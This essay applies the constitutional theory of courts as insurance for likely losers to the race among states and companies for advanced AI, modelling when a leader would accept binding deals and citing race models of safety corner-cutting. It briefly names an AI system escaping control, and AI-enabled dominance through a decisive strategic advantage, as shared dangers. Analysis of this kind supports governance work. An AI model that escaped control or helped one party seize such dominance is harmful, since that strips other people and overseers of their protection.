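# Uncertainty about who will win the AI race as a motive for binding institutions

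## Why a party that may lose wants limits on the winner

Insurance theory, from the study of constitutions, holds that politicians create independent courts and other checks on power because they may lose power and would then need protection from whoever holds it. Since the 2010s, writers on artificial intelligence have applied the same reasoning to the companies and states competing to build the most advanced AI. While nobody knows who will win, each competitor has a selfish reason to want limits on the winner. If that is right, this reason should weaken as one competitor takes a clear lead.

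The theory grew out of a puzzle about why politicians would accept judicial review, the power of judges to strike down laws or government acts that breach the constitution. The people who write constitutions are mostly politicians who hope to govern under them, and a court with this power will sooner or later forbid a government, quite possibly theirs, something it badly wants to do. In *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts*, the legal scholar Ginsburg (2002) objected that the common answer, that judicial review protects citizens from their rulers, explains only why citizens would want it. Citizens do not draft constitutions, and they are too numerous and scattered to supervise the negotiators. An explanation therefore has to show what the politicians gain from judicial review.

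Ginsburg argues that constitutional courts insure parties against losing elections. Constitution-making is a two-stage game in which the parties choose the institutions and then fight an election whose result depends partly on chance. A party sure of winning wants a free hand, but one that may end up in opposition wants somewhere to challenge the government. It will accept being overruled now and then if losing without a court would be worse. Ramseyer's *The Puzzling (In)Dependence of Courts* (1994) had already set out two conditions for independent judges: politicians expect elections to continue, and they do not expect to keep winning them. If either condition fails, politicians do better with courts they can steer. Ginsburg applied the argument to constitutional courts, and then developed it in a 2003 book on Taiwan, South Korea and Mongolia. According to the American Bar Foundation's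 summary of *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2009), "insurance" for likely losers can help democracy take hold.

Ginsburg uses the word "insurance" in a loose sense, but draws several parallels. Judicial review lets parties agree on a constitution when some of them fear what the others will do with it, just as insurance lets people sign contracts that would otherwise be too risky. It is also inexpensive, since a court needs only a few judges and costs far less than a second chamber of parliament. And judicial review doesn't have to be perfectly reliable to be worth having, just as people buy insurance even though insurers sometimes go bankrupt.

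Ginsburg argues that the winner of an election is deterred from abolishing the court because constitutions are hard to amend and manipulating judges hurts a government politically. This argument is the part of the theory that applies least well to AI.

### Two rival explanations

William Landes and Richard Posner gave a different answer in a 1975 article, *The Independent Judiciary in an Interest-Group Perspective*. In their model, legislators in effect sell laws to interest groups. A law is worth more to the buyer if independent judges will hold later legislators to the original bargain, so legislators keep judges independent to raise the price they can charge. This is pre-commitment theory, in which powerful actors accept checks to make their own promises believable.

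A well-known weakness of Landes and Posner's model is that a later legislature that dislikes a law can repeal it instead of pressuring the judges. The legislature also controls the judges' pay and budgets. *Reassessing the role of the independent judiciary in enforcing interest-group bargains* (Boudreaux and Pritchard, 1994) added that courts stay independent only if legislators, and judges too, manage to act collectively, a problem that Landes and Posner ignored. Ginsburg grants that the argument works for a legislature that wants to stop administrative agencies from disregarding its deals. It explains the origins of constitutional courts less well.

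The political scientist Ran Hirschl argues that people in power strengthen courts when they fear losing that power. Hirschl (2004), in *The Political Origins of the New Constitutionalism*, attributes such reforms to a coalition of "hegemonic yet threatened" political elites, economic interests and senior judges. The elites expect to do worse in elections, so they move decisions to the courts, beyond the reach of elections. According to a *Book Note* in the McGill Law Journal on Hirschl's *Towards Juristocracy*, they are most likely to do this when they control judicial appointments and can be fairly sure how the judges will rule. Hirschl's examples include Canada in 1982, New Zealand in 1990 and Britain in 1998, which all strengthened their judges without a change of regime. The worldwide spread of democracy cannot explain these cases, and a general post-war commitment to human rights cannot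 explain why they came in those years and not a decade or two earlier. Hirschl (2004), in *Hegemonic Preservation in Action?*, gave a similar explanation for the proposed constitution of the European Union, arguing that risk-averse power-holders saw enlargement coming and wanted to entrench their preferences.

Hirschl's account is easily confused with Ginsburg's insurance account because in both, politicians act out of fear of losing. But Ginsburg's parties want the protection of a court that may rule against any of them, whereas Hirschl's elites rely on friendly judges to preserve their own preferences.

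The accounts disagree most when one party is dominant. If insurance is the motive, the court should be weak, because the dominant party expects to govern and wants freedom to act. Ginsburg derives the opposite from pre-commitment, since smaller parties fear a larger leading party more and will demand more constraints before they sign. Hirschl argues that a dominant elite keeps its power to itself while it feels safe, but gives some of it to judges when its dominance is declining.

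However, the pre-commitment prediction doesn't explain why a dominant party would accept checks. Small parties want them out of fear, but the dominant party has to agree, and it will do so only if it needs something the others can withhold, such as their signatures or their willingness to keep the peace. Whether the leader needs anything of this kind is also the question for any AI company or state with a clear lead.

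One party governed Japan almost without a break from 1955 to 1993. Rasmusen and Ramseyer (2001), in *Why Are Japanese Judges So Conservative in Politically Charged Cases?*, followed the postings of about 400 lower-court judges. Those who deferred to the ruling party in politically charged disputes got better posts than those who did not. Japan's constitution guaranteed judicial independence throughout, but these judges lacked de facto independence, the freedom that courts have in practice. Insurance theory predicts this, and Ginsburg's own regressions on eighteen countries also support the theory. Still, Japan is one country, and other features of its judiciary might explain the pattern.

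### From parties to AI contenders

In the AI version of this argument, contenders take the place of parties. A contender is a company or state with a real chance of leading in the most advanced AI. The states are the United States and China, and the companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. Contenders compete within countries as well as between them, because a company can win while its rivals at home lose.

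Winning the AI race could mean anything from taking the largest share of a very large market to gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. In the usual account, that advantage comes from an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast AI progress driven by AI doing AI research. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that the computing power available for running AI systems grows about 2.5-fold a year and the efficiency of running them about tenfold. Together, these rates imply an AI research workforce that grows about 25-fold a year, compared with less than 5% a year for human research effort. If those rates held once AI matched human researchers, a lead of a few months might become a gap that no rival could close.

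A decisive strategic advantage changes the theory in two opposing ways. The loser of an election gets another chance in a few years, but the loser here may never get one, which makes insurance more valuable to everyone beforehand. Afterwards, however, the winner has no future defeat to insure against, so Ramseyer's condition that the contests continue no longer holds. Rasmusen and Ramseyer (2001), in *When are Judges and Bureaucrats Left Independent?*, traced judicial independence to parties that alternate in office, which gives each a reason to leave the courts alone during its own turn. A contender who expects to win once and for all has no such reason. The obstacles Ginsburg relies on, a difficult amendment procedure and an angry public, might not restrain it much either.

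A binding institution is a court, treaty body, trust or technical arrangement that the winner cannot easily ignore or abolish. For a company, it could be a law that courts will enforce, or a trust with the power to replace the directors. A company's published promise to share its profits does not count if its board can withdraw it. Binding a state is harder, because a foreign rival has little reason to rely on that state's own courts. The rival might trust a treaty body with inspectors, or a physical arrangement that leaves no single country in control of everything the technology needs. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend a similar arrangement, in which data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain are spread across democratic countries. That would make it harder for any one democracy to take everything, but it would do nothing to reassure China.

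### The argument for a deal before the finish

Nick Bostrom gave an early statement of the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide to the book's discussion of collaboration, Bostrom thought that rival projects should start to collaborate early, while they do not know which of them stands to gain more from it. But early on, few people think the project important enough to negotiate over, and by the time they do, they may also have a fair idea of who is winning. As a stopgap, Bostrom proposed a moral norm, the "common good principle", under which developers would build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, only for the benefit of all humanity. One member of the reading group replied that everyone would favour the principle until somebody gained an advantage, and that whoever gained it would be unlikely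 to share.

In the same guide, the policy researcher Miles Brundage pointed out that many of Bostrom's proposals assume AI will be easy to improve quickly, but improving it may be a long, incremental slog. If so, the lead could change hands several times, and the contest would look more like the ordinary party politics for which Ramseyer and Ginsburg built their theory.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, observe that nobody is sure when or where advanced AI will arrive, or who will build it. Most people also value each extra dollar less than the one before. Before the outcome is known, most people would therefore stand to gain from an "insurance-like scheme" that redistributes part of the winnings. The paper extends this argument from wealth to power, suggesting that most people would rather be certain of control over their own life than take a 10%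 chance of power over ten people's lives and a 90% chance of no power.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the US and China could, in principle, agree now that whichever of them reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both would accept because each prefers a guaranteed 20% of power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling all of them. Once superintelligence exists, the winner no longer has any incentive to share. They argue that agreement will also become harder within a country. Almost everyone in the US might agree today that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government, but people who come to see themselves as likely winners will work to keep what they have gained.

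The comparison between a sure 20% and a 20% chance of everything rests on an unstated assumption that contenders are risk-averse. The two options have the same average, so a contender who isn't risk-averse would gain nothing from the swap. Ginsburg's theory depends less on this assumption. Ginsburg gives the example of a risk-averse party that would rather govern for one year for certain than take a one-in-four chance of governing for four, but holds that even a risk-neutral party in that position would want judicial review, because it will more likely than not be out of office.

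The example also matches the guaranteed share to the odds of winning. A government that put its own chances at 80% would reject a sure 20%. The comparison explains only why both sides might want the deal. It assumes that the deal would bind the winner, which may be the hardest part to arrange. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* similarly concludes that resource-sharing deals between major powers look the most promising of the early agreements it considers, but also the least tractable.

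### Shared danger, and the imagined veil

Contenders may want common rules because some dangers, such as an engineered plague or an AI system that escapes control, would harm winner and loser alike. This shared-danger motive does not depend on who wins. Bostrom and colleagues describe a race in which developers cut safety research and skip tests to get there first, and all humans bear the resulting risk whether or not they take part.

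The insurance motive and the shared-danger motive can exist separately. If everyone knew who would win, the future winner would have no reason to insure itself against losing, but it would still have good reason to fear a catastrophe and so would keep the shared-danger motive. If the technology were perfectly safe and the winner unknown, the parties would have only the insurance motive, which would be just as strong as before.

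Fear of catastrophe gives states and companies a reason to support safety tests, inspections and limits on dangerous research, while fear of losing the race gives them a reason to support guarantees of sovereignty, a share of the gains, and a court or treaty body that can hold the winner to these commitments. A state or company that agrees to safety testing has therefore not shown that it would accept limits on its own power, and much of what looks like evidence that AI contenders are insuring themselves against losing may be evidence of shared danger. Some institutions would serve both purposes, since inspectors who can check a data centre for unsafe experiments can probably also find out whether its owner is preparing to dominate everyone else.

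Both papers discuss the insurance argument under the heading "veil of ignorance", a phrase from the philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagines people who must choose the principles of their society without knowing their class, social status or natural talents. The economist John Harsanyi, whose similar idea appears in the textbook appendix *Other Cooperation Mechanisms*, has the chooser assume an equal chance of being anyone. Both veils are thought experiments for working out what would be fair by removing all knowledge of one's own position.

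Unlike the choosers behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, AI contenders know who they are. They know how many chips they own and roughly how good their models are, and each has some estimate of its chances. They don't know who will win, but they learn more about that every month, so their uncertainty can shrink in a way that Rawls's veil doesn't allow. Their uncertainty also gives them reason to protect far fewer people. A chooser behind the veil has to allow for turning out to be a villager in a country with no AI industry. In the real race, that villager is certain not to win and has nothing to offer the contenders in exchange for protection. Bostrom and colleagues argue that fairness entitles such people to a share of the benefits because they bear a share of the risk. But wanting insurance against losing gives the contenders no self-interested reason to grant that share, and a deal that fully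 satisfied Washington and Beijing could leave everyone else unprotected.

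## How the value of a deal changes with the odds of winning

In Ginsburg's version of insurance theory, a party will accept judicial review if its chance of losing, multiplied by the harm losing would do it, exceeds the harm it would suffer from the court's checks. Suppose losing would do a party 100 units of harm and the checks would do it 20. The party then wants the court as long as its chance of losing is above 20%. If losing would do it 1,000 units of harm, that threshold falls to 2%.

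A party with a clear lead may still have a motive to accept binding institutions if losing would be bad enough. A party that is 90% sure of winning should reject the court if the harm from losing is 100 and accept it if the harm is 1,000. The larger figure may be more realistic for AI contenders, because a rival with a decisive strategic advantage could take far more from them than a new government usually takes from the opposition.

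Ginsburg adds that politicians want a court more when they expect the judges to be loyal to them. But judges loyal to one party make a court less attractive to the other, so two contenders negotiating over a treaty body can't both have this advantage.

The inequality assumes that a party bears the disadvantages of the court whether it wins or loses. In practice, it bears most of them in office, when the court strikes down the party's laws. If it bears them only in office, the break-even chance of losing in the example falls from 20% to about 17%. The difference is small here, but it becomes important when the winner has to give up a lot.

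The political scientists Epperly and Zeng (2025) have since refined the inequality in *Supplemental information for "The Demand for Insurance"*. In their model, a leader may stay in office, lose office and live in peace, or lose office and then face prison, exile or death. An independent court makes punishment after losing office less likely but doesn't change the leader's chance of staying in office. The demand for insurance is therefore the chance of losing office multiplied by the risk of punishment after losing it, and the leader accepts the court once this product passes a threshold. The threshold is higher if the leader gives up more by accepting the court, and lower if the court protects better or a peaceful retirement is worth more.

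Suppose, for illustration, that a leader values staying in office at 1, a peaceful retirement at 0.5 and punishment at 0. An independent court removes 60% of the risk of punishment but lowers every payoff by 0.03. The leader wants the court once the chance of losing office, multiplied by the chance that an ousted leader would be punished without the court, reaches 0.03 / (0.6 × 0.5), or 0.1. In a country where half of ousted leaders would be punished without a court, the chance of losing office has to reach 20%. In a country where only a fifth would be, it has to reach 50%. If the court lowers payoffs by twice as much, these thresholds double to 40% and 100%, so the leader in the safer country wants a court only when certain to lose.

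Two leaders with the same odds of winning can therefore disagree about whether they want a deal. The same should be true of AI contenders. The founders of a company that loses the race will probably still be rich, whereas a state might lose its independence to a rival with a decisive strategic advantage. So a state should still want limits on the winner at odds where a company no longer would.

But people do not always follow this arithmetic. Epperly and Zeng cite experimental evidence that people buy comparatively little insurance against severe but unlikely losses. A government with a 2% chance of losing everything might well ignore that risk.

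### What each side would need to give up the race

In Ginsburg's account, what a party gives up by creating a court is fixed. Two contenders who agree to share the gains from AI can negotiate how much the winner hands over. In a March 2026 Forethought paper on early agreements, Fin Moorhouse works out which amounts both sides would accept.

Moorhouse starts with two risk-averse parties and a coin toss that will give one of them 100 units of resources and the other 25. Each values resources by their square root, so 100 units are worth 10 and 25 units are worth 5. The gamble is worth 7.5 on average. If the parties agree to split their combined resources equally, each gets 62.5 units for certain, which is worth about 7.9. Both gain, although neither can expect more resources than before.

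The main model applies this to the US and China. It assumes that, without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage. The winner controls 10,000 units of resources and the loser falls back to 1. The US wins with probability p and China with probability 1 − p, and both governments agree on p. Each has logarithmic utility, so going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much to it as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

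On this scale 10,000 units are worth 4 and 1 unit is worth 0, so racing is worth 4p to the US and 4(1 − p) to China. A side's certainty equivalent is the sure amount that it values as much as its gamble. This is 10^(4p) units for the US and 10^(4(1 − p)) for China. At even odds both come to 100, so either government would rather have 101 units for certain than a coin toss between 10,000 and 1.

Each side's certainty equivalent is the least it would accept in a deal. The surplus is what remains of the 10,000 units after both sides receive their minimum, and they can divide it however they like. At even odds, the two minimums add up to 200 units, which leaves a surplus of 9,800.

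| Leader's chance of winning | Leader's minimum (units) | Rival's minimum (units) | Surplus as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 98.0% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 60.2% |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 36.9% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 8.8% |

As the leader's chance of winning rises, the surplus falls slowly at first and then very fast. A leader with a 90% chance still has much to gain from an agreement, but most of that gain disappears over the last few percentage points. Both sides would accept an equal split of 5,000 units each as long as the US's chance of winning is between about 8% and 92%. Outside that range, the leader would rather race than share equally, though it would still accept some less equal split.

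The model therefore gives some support to the idea that the motive fades, but it fades only when one side is very likely to win. Few observers of a real race would feel able to put one side's chances above 92%.

### Why waiting usually costs something

The odds will change as the governments learn more. Forethought assumes that they share one honest estimate of p. Such an estimate has no predictable drift (it is a martingale), because if both governments expected p to be higher next year, they would raise it now. Plotted against p, the surplus forms an arch that is highest at even odds and steeper towards the ends, so a move away from even odds reduces the surplus by more than an equal move towards them increases it. The average future surplus is therefore smaller than the present one, whatever the odds are today.

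In a new calculation with Forethought's formulas, a leader has an 80% chance of winning, and the next piece of news will move this to either 90% or 70%, with equal probability. The surplus from a deal is 8,409 units today. After the news, it will be 6,016 units if the leader's chance rises to 90% or 9,353 if it falls to 70%, which averages 7,685.

A deal next year would divide the same 10,000 units as a deal today. But on average there will be 724 fewer units left to bargain over, because the two sides, mainly the leader, will be able to insist on larger minimums.

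For this reason the leader may delay signing. Suppose that, whenever the parties sign, each gets its minimum plus half the surplus. In the example the leader would get 5,789 units today. If it waits for the news, it will get either 6,989 or 5,308. With logarithmic utility, it values that gamble the same as a certain 6,091 units, so it would rather wait. Its rival would get 4,211 units today but values waiting at only 3,759, so it would rather sign now.

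Forethought argues that a side payment can solve this. The rival has more to lose from delay than the leader has to gain, so it can offer the leader better terms for signing now. In the example, an extra 400 units would be enough. The leader would get 6,189 and the rival 3,811, and both would do better than by waiting. Forethought concludes that both sides should prefer an early deal even when one is already well ahead.

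That conclusion holds under its assumptions, but the gain can be small. In the example, signing before the news is worth only about 150 units to the two sides together, or 1.5% of the total, because they expect to make a deal afterwards anyway. If the news would instead move the leader's chance of winning to 99% or 61%, signing first would be worth about 1,540 units. The urgency of a deal therefore depends on how much the next stretch of the race will reveal and whether a deal will still be possible afterwards.

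### How much depends on risk aversion

Logarithmic utility is a strong assumption, and the size of the surplus depends heavily on it. The following figures are also new calculations, using the same 10,000 units for the winner and 1 for the loser.

With square-root utility, a milder form of risk aversion, each side's certainty equivalent at even odds is 2,550 units instead of 100, and the surplus is about 49% of the total instead of 98%. The surplus falls to 18% when the leader has a 90% chance of winning, and to 2% at 99%. The leader also rejects an equal split much sooner, once its chance of winning passes about 70%. With linear utility, where every unit is worth as much as the last, there is no surplus at any odds, and the leader rejects an equal split as soon as it has any lead.

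The stakes also affect how likely a leader must be to win before it rejects an equal split, though less than one might expect. If the loser kept 100 units instead of 1, a leader with logarithmic utility would reject the split when its chance of winning exceeded 85%, instead of 92%. If the loser kept 1 unit and the winner got a million, the limit would rise to 95%. With square-root utility, the limit stays near 70% even when the prize is larger.

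It isn't obvious which curve describes a real contender. A government that mainly wants to survive and keep its people prosperous will be very risk-averse, because a small share of the resources would be enough. A leader who wants to remake the world according to an ideology has a use for every additional unit of resources, so their curve may be close to linear. Forethought makes a similar point about people with impartial moral aims, whose desire for more resources may not level off as self-interested desire does. An investor with shares in several AI developers is partly insured and may not much care which of them wins. The founders and employees of each company are usually more exposed to the risk that it loses.

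Ginsburg's theory does not need risk aversion because the bargain it describes does not divide a fixed quantity of resources. In that kind of division, each unit the loser receives comes from the winner. Without risk aversion, a contender gains from such an exchange only if it expects to lose, so a leader always refuses. In the court example, losing without protection reduced the party's payoff by 100, while the checks reduced it by only 20. Even a party that doesn't mind risk would accept the checks if its chance of losing were high enough.

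Some promises that AI contenders might make to each other resemble the court in this respect. A winner that wrecked its rival's cities or imprisoned its engineers would probably harm the rival much more than it helped itself. By promising not to do these things, each contender would give up little if it won and might be spared a great deal of harm if it lost. The case for such protections is therefore more robust than the case for sharing resources, because it does not depend on how governments feel about risk.

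Stephenson (2003), in *When the Devil Turns …*, disagrees with Ginsburg about risk aversion. In Stephenson's formal model, competing parties use an independent court to enforce mutual restraint, and they keep supporting it only if politics is sufficiently competitive, the court's rulings are sufficiently moderate, and the parties are sufficiently risk-averse and forward-looking. Ginsburg explains why parties create a court before an election, while Stephenson explains why a party that has already won would tolerate one, which is harder to explain. Moderate rulings limit how much a party gives up by accepting the court, as in Ginsburg's inequality. The need for risk aversion makes sense if parties take turns imposing their policies, since a risk-neutral party might be as happy with complete control half of the time as with partial control all of the time.

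### When both sides expect to win

Forethought's example assumes that the governments agree about the odds, but real governments may each think they are ahead. If the US and China each put their own chance of winning at 95%, each will demand at least 6,310 units, and there are only 10,000 to divide. If they are equally overconfident, both will reject an equal split once each puts its own chance above about 92% with logarithmic utility, or 70% with square-root utility. No other fixed split would work either, because giving one side more leaves less for the other.

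These limits allow for a lot of overconfidence. Two governments that each claim an 85% chance of winning can't both be right, but they should still make a deal if their utility is logarithmic. With square-root utility they would not, and with linear utility even slight overconfidence on both sides rules out a deal.

Economists have studied the same problem in lawsuits. Yildiz (2010), in *Bargaining with Optimism*, describes a plaintiff and a defendant who can save their legal costs by settling out of court. If both are risk-neutral, they will fail to settle when their estimates of the plaintiff's chances differ by more than their combined legal costs as a fraction of the award. With an award of 100 and combined costs of 20, a gap of more than 20 percentage points prevents a settlement. Yildiz also reports that risk aversion makes settlement easier when the main uncertainty is how the judge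 will rule.

All-or-nothing rules magnify the effect of optimism. In a model by James Andreoni and Ray Madoff that Yildiz presents, a judge either awards the full sum if the evidence passes a halfway mark, or awards a sum in proportion to the strength of the evidence. Suppose the plaintiff puts the strength of the evidence between 40% and 80%, and the defendant puts it between 20% and 60%, with all values in each range equally likely. Under the proportional rule, the awards they expect differ by 20% of the full sum. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the difference is 50%, because the plaintiff sees a 75% chance of passing the halfway mark and the defendant sees a 25% chance.

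In a race for a decisive strategic advantage in AI, the winner takes everything. Two governments that disagree only slightly about how good their technology will be may therefore disagree a great deal about who will win, which makes a deal harder to reach.

Overconfidence can also overturn the argument for signing early. When the parties share one estimate, neither expects future news to favour it. An overconfident party expects the news to favour it and expects its rival to see the same news and give way. *Waiting to Persuade* (Yildiz, 2004) shows that such parties may wait a long time before they agree. If they expect to learn nothing, or to learn slowly enough, they settle at once despite their optimism, because there is no point in waiting for the other side to change its mind. In the models surveyed in *Bargaining with Optimism*, waiting to learn can waste about 17% of what the parties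 are dividing, and waiting for a deadline can waste about half.

Simsek and Yildiz (2009), in *Durable Bargaining Power and Stochastic Deadlines*, find a similar delay before any event that will settle who is stronger for some time. Their main example is an election. If both parties in a legislature expect to do well, they may pass nothing in the months before it and make a deal soon afterwards, when they can agree on how strong each is.

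AI contenders have the same reason to wait for a major model release or for the start of an intelligence explosion. But in Simsek and Yildiz's model, the legislators still need each other after the election because nobody gets anything without an agreement, whereas a contender that won a decisive strategic advantage would not need anyone's agreement. Two overconfident governments could each wait for evidence that they expect will persuade the other to make concessions, but by the time it arrives, one of them may no longer have any reason to negotiate.

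### Terms that depend on what happens

If disagreement about the odds prevents the parties from agreeing on a fixed split, they can try to make use of the disagreement. Lawyers already do this with "high-low" contracts, which Yildiz describes. The two sides still go to trial, but they agree beforehand that the defendant will pay a high sum if it loses and a low sum if it wins. Each side can bet on its own case, and the contract protects both from an extreme verdict.

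Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, worked out the general form of such agreements. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. An equal division gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each of them expects 0.9 × 30, or 27, so both prefer this bet to an equal division.

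The theorem covers any machine, company or other agent that acts for two owners with different beliefs. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one owner without being worse for the other. Such a policy must give each owner's interests a starting weight, then multiply it by the probability that the owner had assigned to whatever the agent has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's. She gets the whole cake, since in this example any weight more than twice Bob's is enough. If the owners have the same beliefs, the weights never change, and the result reduces to an older theorem of Harsanyi's.

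An earlier version by Critch alone, *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), applies the idea directly to AI races. Critch imagines two nations that must decide whether to share one very powerful AI system or build separate ones. They will build their own if sharing is not attractive enough to both or if the bargaining is too complicated. Sharing is more attractive when the terms let each nation expect to profit from its own beliefs.

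The same approach can make a deal acceptable to both sides in Forethought's model. Suppose both governments put their own chance of winning at 95%, which is too high for either to accept an equal split. They could agree to give 9,000 units to whichever of them is ahead on a set date and 1,000 to the other. If each is also 95% confident of being ahead on that date, each values this agreement at about 8,060 units, compared with 6,310 for racing. By a new calculation, both would accept these terms as long as neither put its own chance above about 98% with logarithmic utility, or 86% with square-root utility. For the equal split, the limits were 92% and 70%. The side that fell behind would still get a thousand times more than it would have after losing the race.

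One might object that such agreements exploit somebody's mistake. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No‐Betting‐Pareto Dominance*, point out that beliefs, unlike tastes, can be wrong, so a trade that rests on incompatible beliefs may show only that at least one party is mistaken. They propose a stricter test, under which a trade counts as an improvement only if all the parties prefer it and some single set of beliefs would justify every party's preference.

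The bet on the cake fails this test. A whole cake for one person is worth 30 in total and two halves are worth 40, so no shared belief about the colour could make both Alice and Bob prefer the bet. The 9,000–1,000 agreement passes if the alternative is a race, because two governments that both believed the odds were even would still prefer it to racing, but it fails if the alternative is an equal split. This kind of agreement is therefore best as a fallback for governments that cannot agree on equal shares.

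In a comment on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), the forum post in which Forethought announced its paper, OscarD suggested a deal that would use disagreement about moral philosophy instead of disagreement about who is ahead. The US and China could jointly build a superintelligence and train it on moral texts from both traditions. Each government presumably thinks its own values are correct, so each might expect the AI to adopt them.

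These schemes also share practical weaknesses. Critch and Russell assume that each party knows what the other believes and that neither wants to change its mind after hearing this. These conditions do not hold for governments with secret AI programmes, because one that announces a 95% chance of winning may believe it or may be bargaining for a larger share. Critch and Russell also note that the parties must still be willing to honour the contract after events have settled its bets. Terms that favour the winner help a little, because a winner gains less by breaking a promise of 1,000 units than one of 5,000. None of these models shows whether even the smaller promise could be enforced.

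### Fixed terms and adjustable terms

The effect of one contender pulling ahead depends on whether the deal's terms can change. Some terms are fixed, such as an equal split, a court with set powers, or a rule that gives every state one vote. A leader supports a fixed term until its odds of winning reach some threshold and then stops, so an observer would see little warning. In the logarithmic model, a contender accepts an equal split as its chance of winning rises from 60% to 90%, but refuses it at 93%.

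A leader would accept a deal at higher odds of winning if the deal required it to give up less. Forethought assumes that each side controls 10 units before the race is decided. Suppose the two governments promise only that the winner will leave the loser with those 10 units, a thousandth of what the winner gained. By a new calculation, a leader with logarithmic utility would accept this until it was about 99.96% sure of winning, and one with square-root utility until it was about 98% sure. The governments might therefore still be able to agree that each state keeps what it already has long after an agreement to share the future equally has become impossible.

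If the parties can renegotiate, nothing so sudden has to happen. The leader can keep negotiating and ask for a larger share. At a 99% chance of winning, it demands at least 91% of the total, and the rival would settle for as little as 0.01%. The rival should still accept a small share, because even 1% of the total is 100 units. That is about ninety times what its remaining chance in the race is worth to it, and as much as the whole race was worth to it when the odds were even. A government that insisted on equal terms at that stage would be giving up a great deal out of pride, as governments have done before.

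## What game theory says about close races and lasting agreements

Contenders have the most to gain from a deal when their odds of winning are even. But they may also race harder then, because a small extra effort could decide who wins. Most formal models of AI races leave out deals. They describe what each contender would do on its own, and therefore what contenders can expect if negotiations fail.

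### Why close races are dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus "enmity". At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

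If every team's capabilities are public, the strongest team wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by enmity. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.9 gives a 10% chance of disaster and a lead of 0.1 gives a 90% chance. A team that is barely ahead cannot be very cautious, because the runner-up could overtake it by taking slightly more risk.

Teams that know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own, also face even odds of winning, yet they are the safest. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, the paper's formulas give a zero chance of disaster if nobody knows any capabilities, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if both know everything. A team that knows the race is close can see that cutting corners might decide the outcome, while a team that knows nothing expects the same cut to improve its chances only a little.

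"Nobody knows who will win" can mean either that the contenders cannot judge their own strength or that they know they are evenly matched. Ginsburg's insurance motive is equally strong in both cases, since it depends only on the chance of losing, but the temptation to take risks is much greater when the contenders know they are evenly matched.

In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. Their "decisiveness" parameter measures how much a lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and a 99% chance when it is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains more by sacrificing safety.

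Publishing capabilities makes states compete less if they turn out to be far apart, but cut safety drastically if they turn out to be close. When luck matters a lot, the first effect is stronger, and public information is safer than private information. When the race is highly decisive and the states are hostile, public information is more dangerous. In the case the paper plots, it becomes more dangerous at a decisiveness of about 6, where a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning.

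Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal while keeping the real figures secret. The United States believed it was far behind and built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961, when it discovered its mistake, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. After the launch of Sputnik, by contrast, the Americans could see that the Soviet space programme was slightly ahead, and they sped up their own. These cases show how the model works but don't test it, since Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to fit.

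A wide gap can also be unsafe. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models a race in which a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, avoids risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the results as showing that a larger gap reduces the risk when hostility is low but increases it when hostility is high.

This is consistent with the argument that even odds favour a deal. When the race is more dangerous, both sides should be willing to give up more for a deal that avoids it. But each side also has more to gain by cheating on a deal it has signed.

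### Whether a shared danger can stop the race

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a shared danger, however large, will not restrain states once a race is under way. In a simplified version of the argument, the first state to deploy AI gains 100 if the AI works, and whoever deploys it, there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe in which each side loses D. A state that is sure its rival is about to deploy expects 80 − 0.2D if it deploys first and −0.2D if it waits. Deploying first is therefore better by 80, whatever the size of D.

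Tan calls this the cancellation effect. It creates a "suicide region", a set of conditions in which rational players deploy even though they expect deploying to leave them worse off. The region grows as the catastrophe gets worse, because deploying has a negative expected payoff in more cases while the incentive to be first stays the same. Tan proposes making the developer liable for the harm or making the winner share the prize. Two contenders who want insurance against losing have their own reason to share the prize, so a deal they signed for that purpose could also make the race safer.

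The cancellation depends on the rival deploying anyway. Tan contrasts this with a RAND Corporation model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AI outweighs the advantage of being first.

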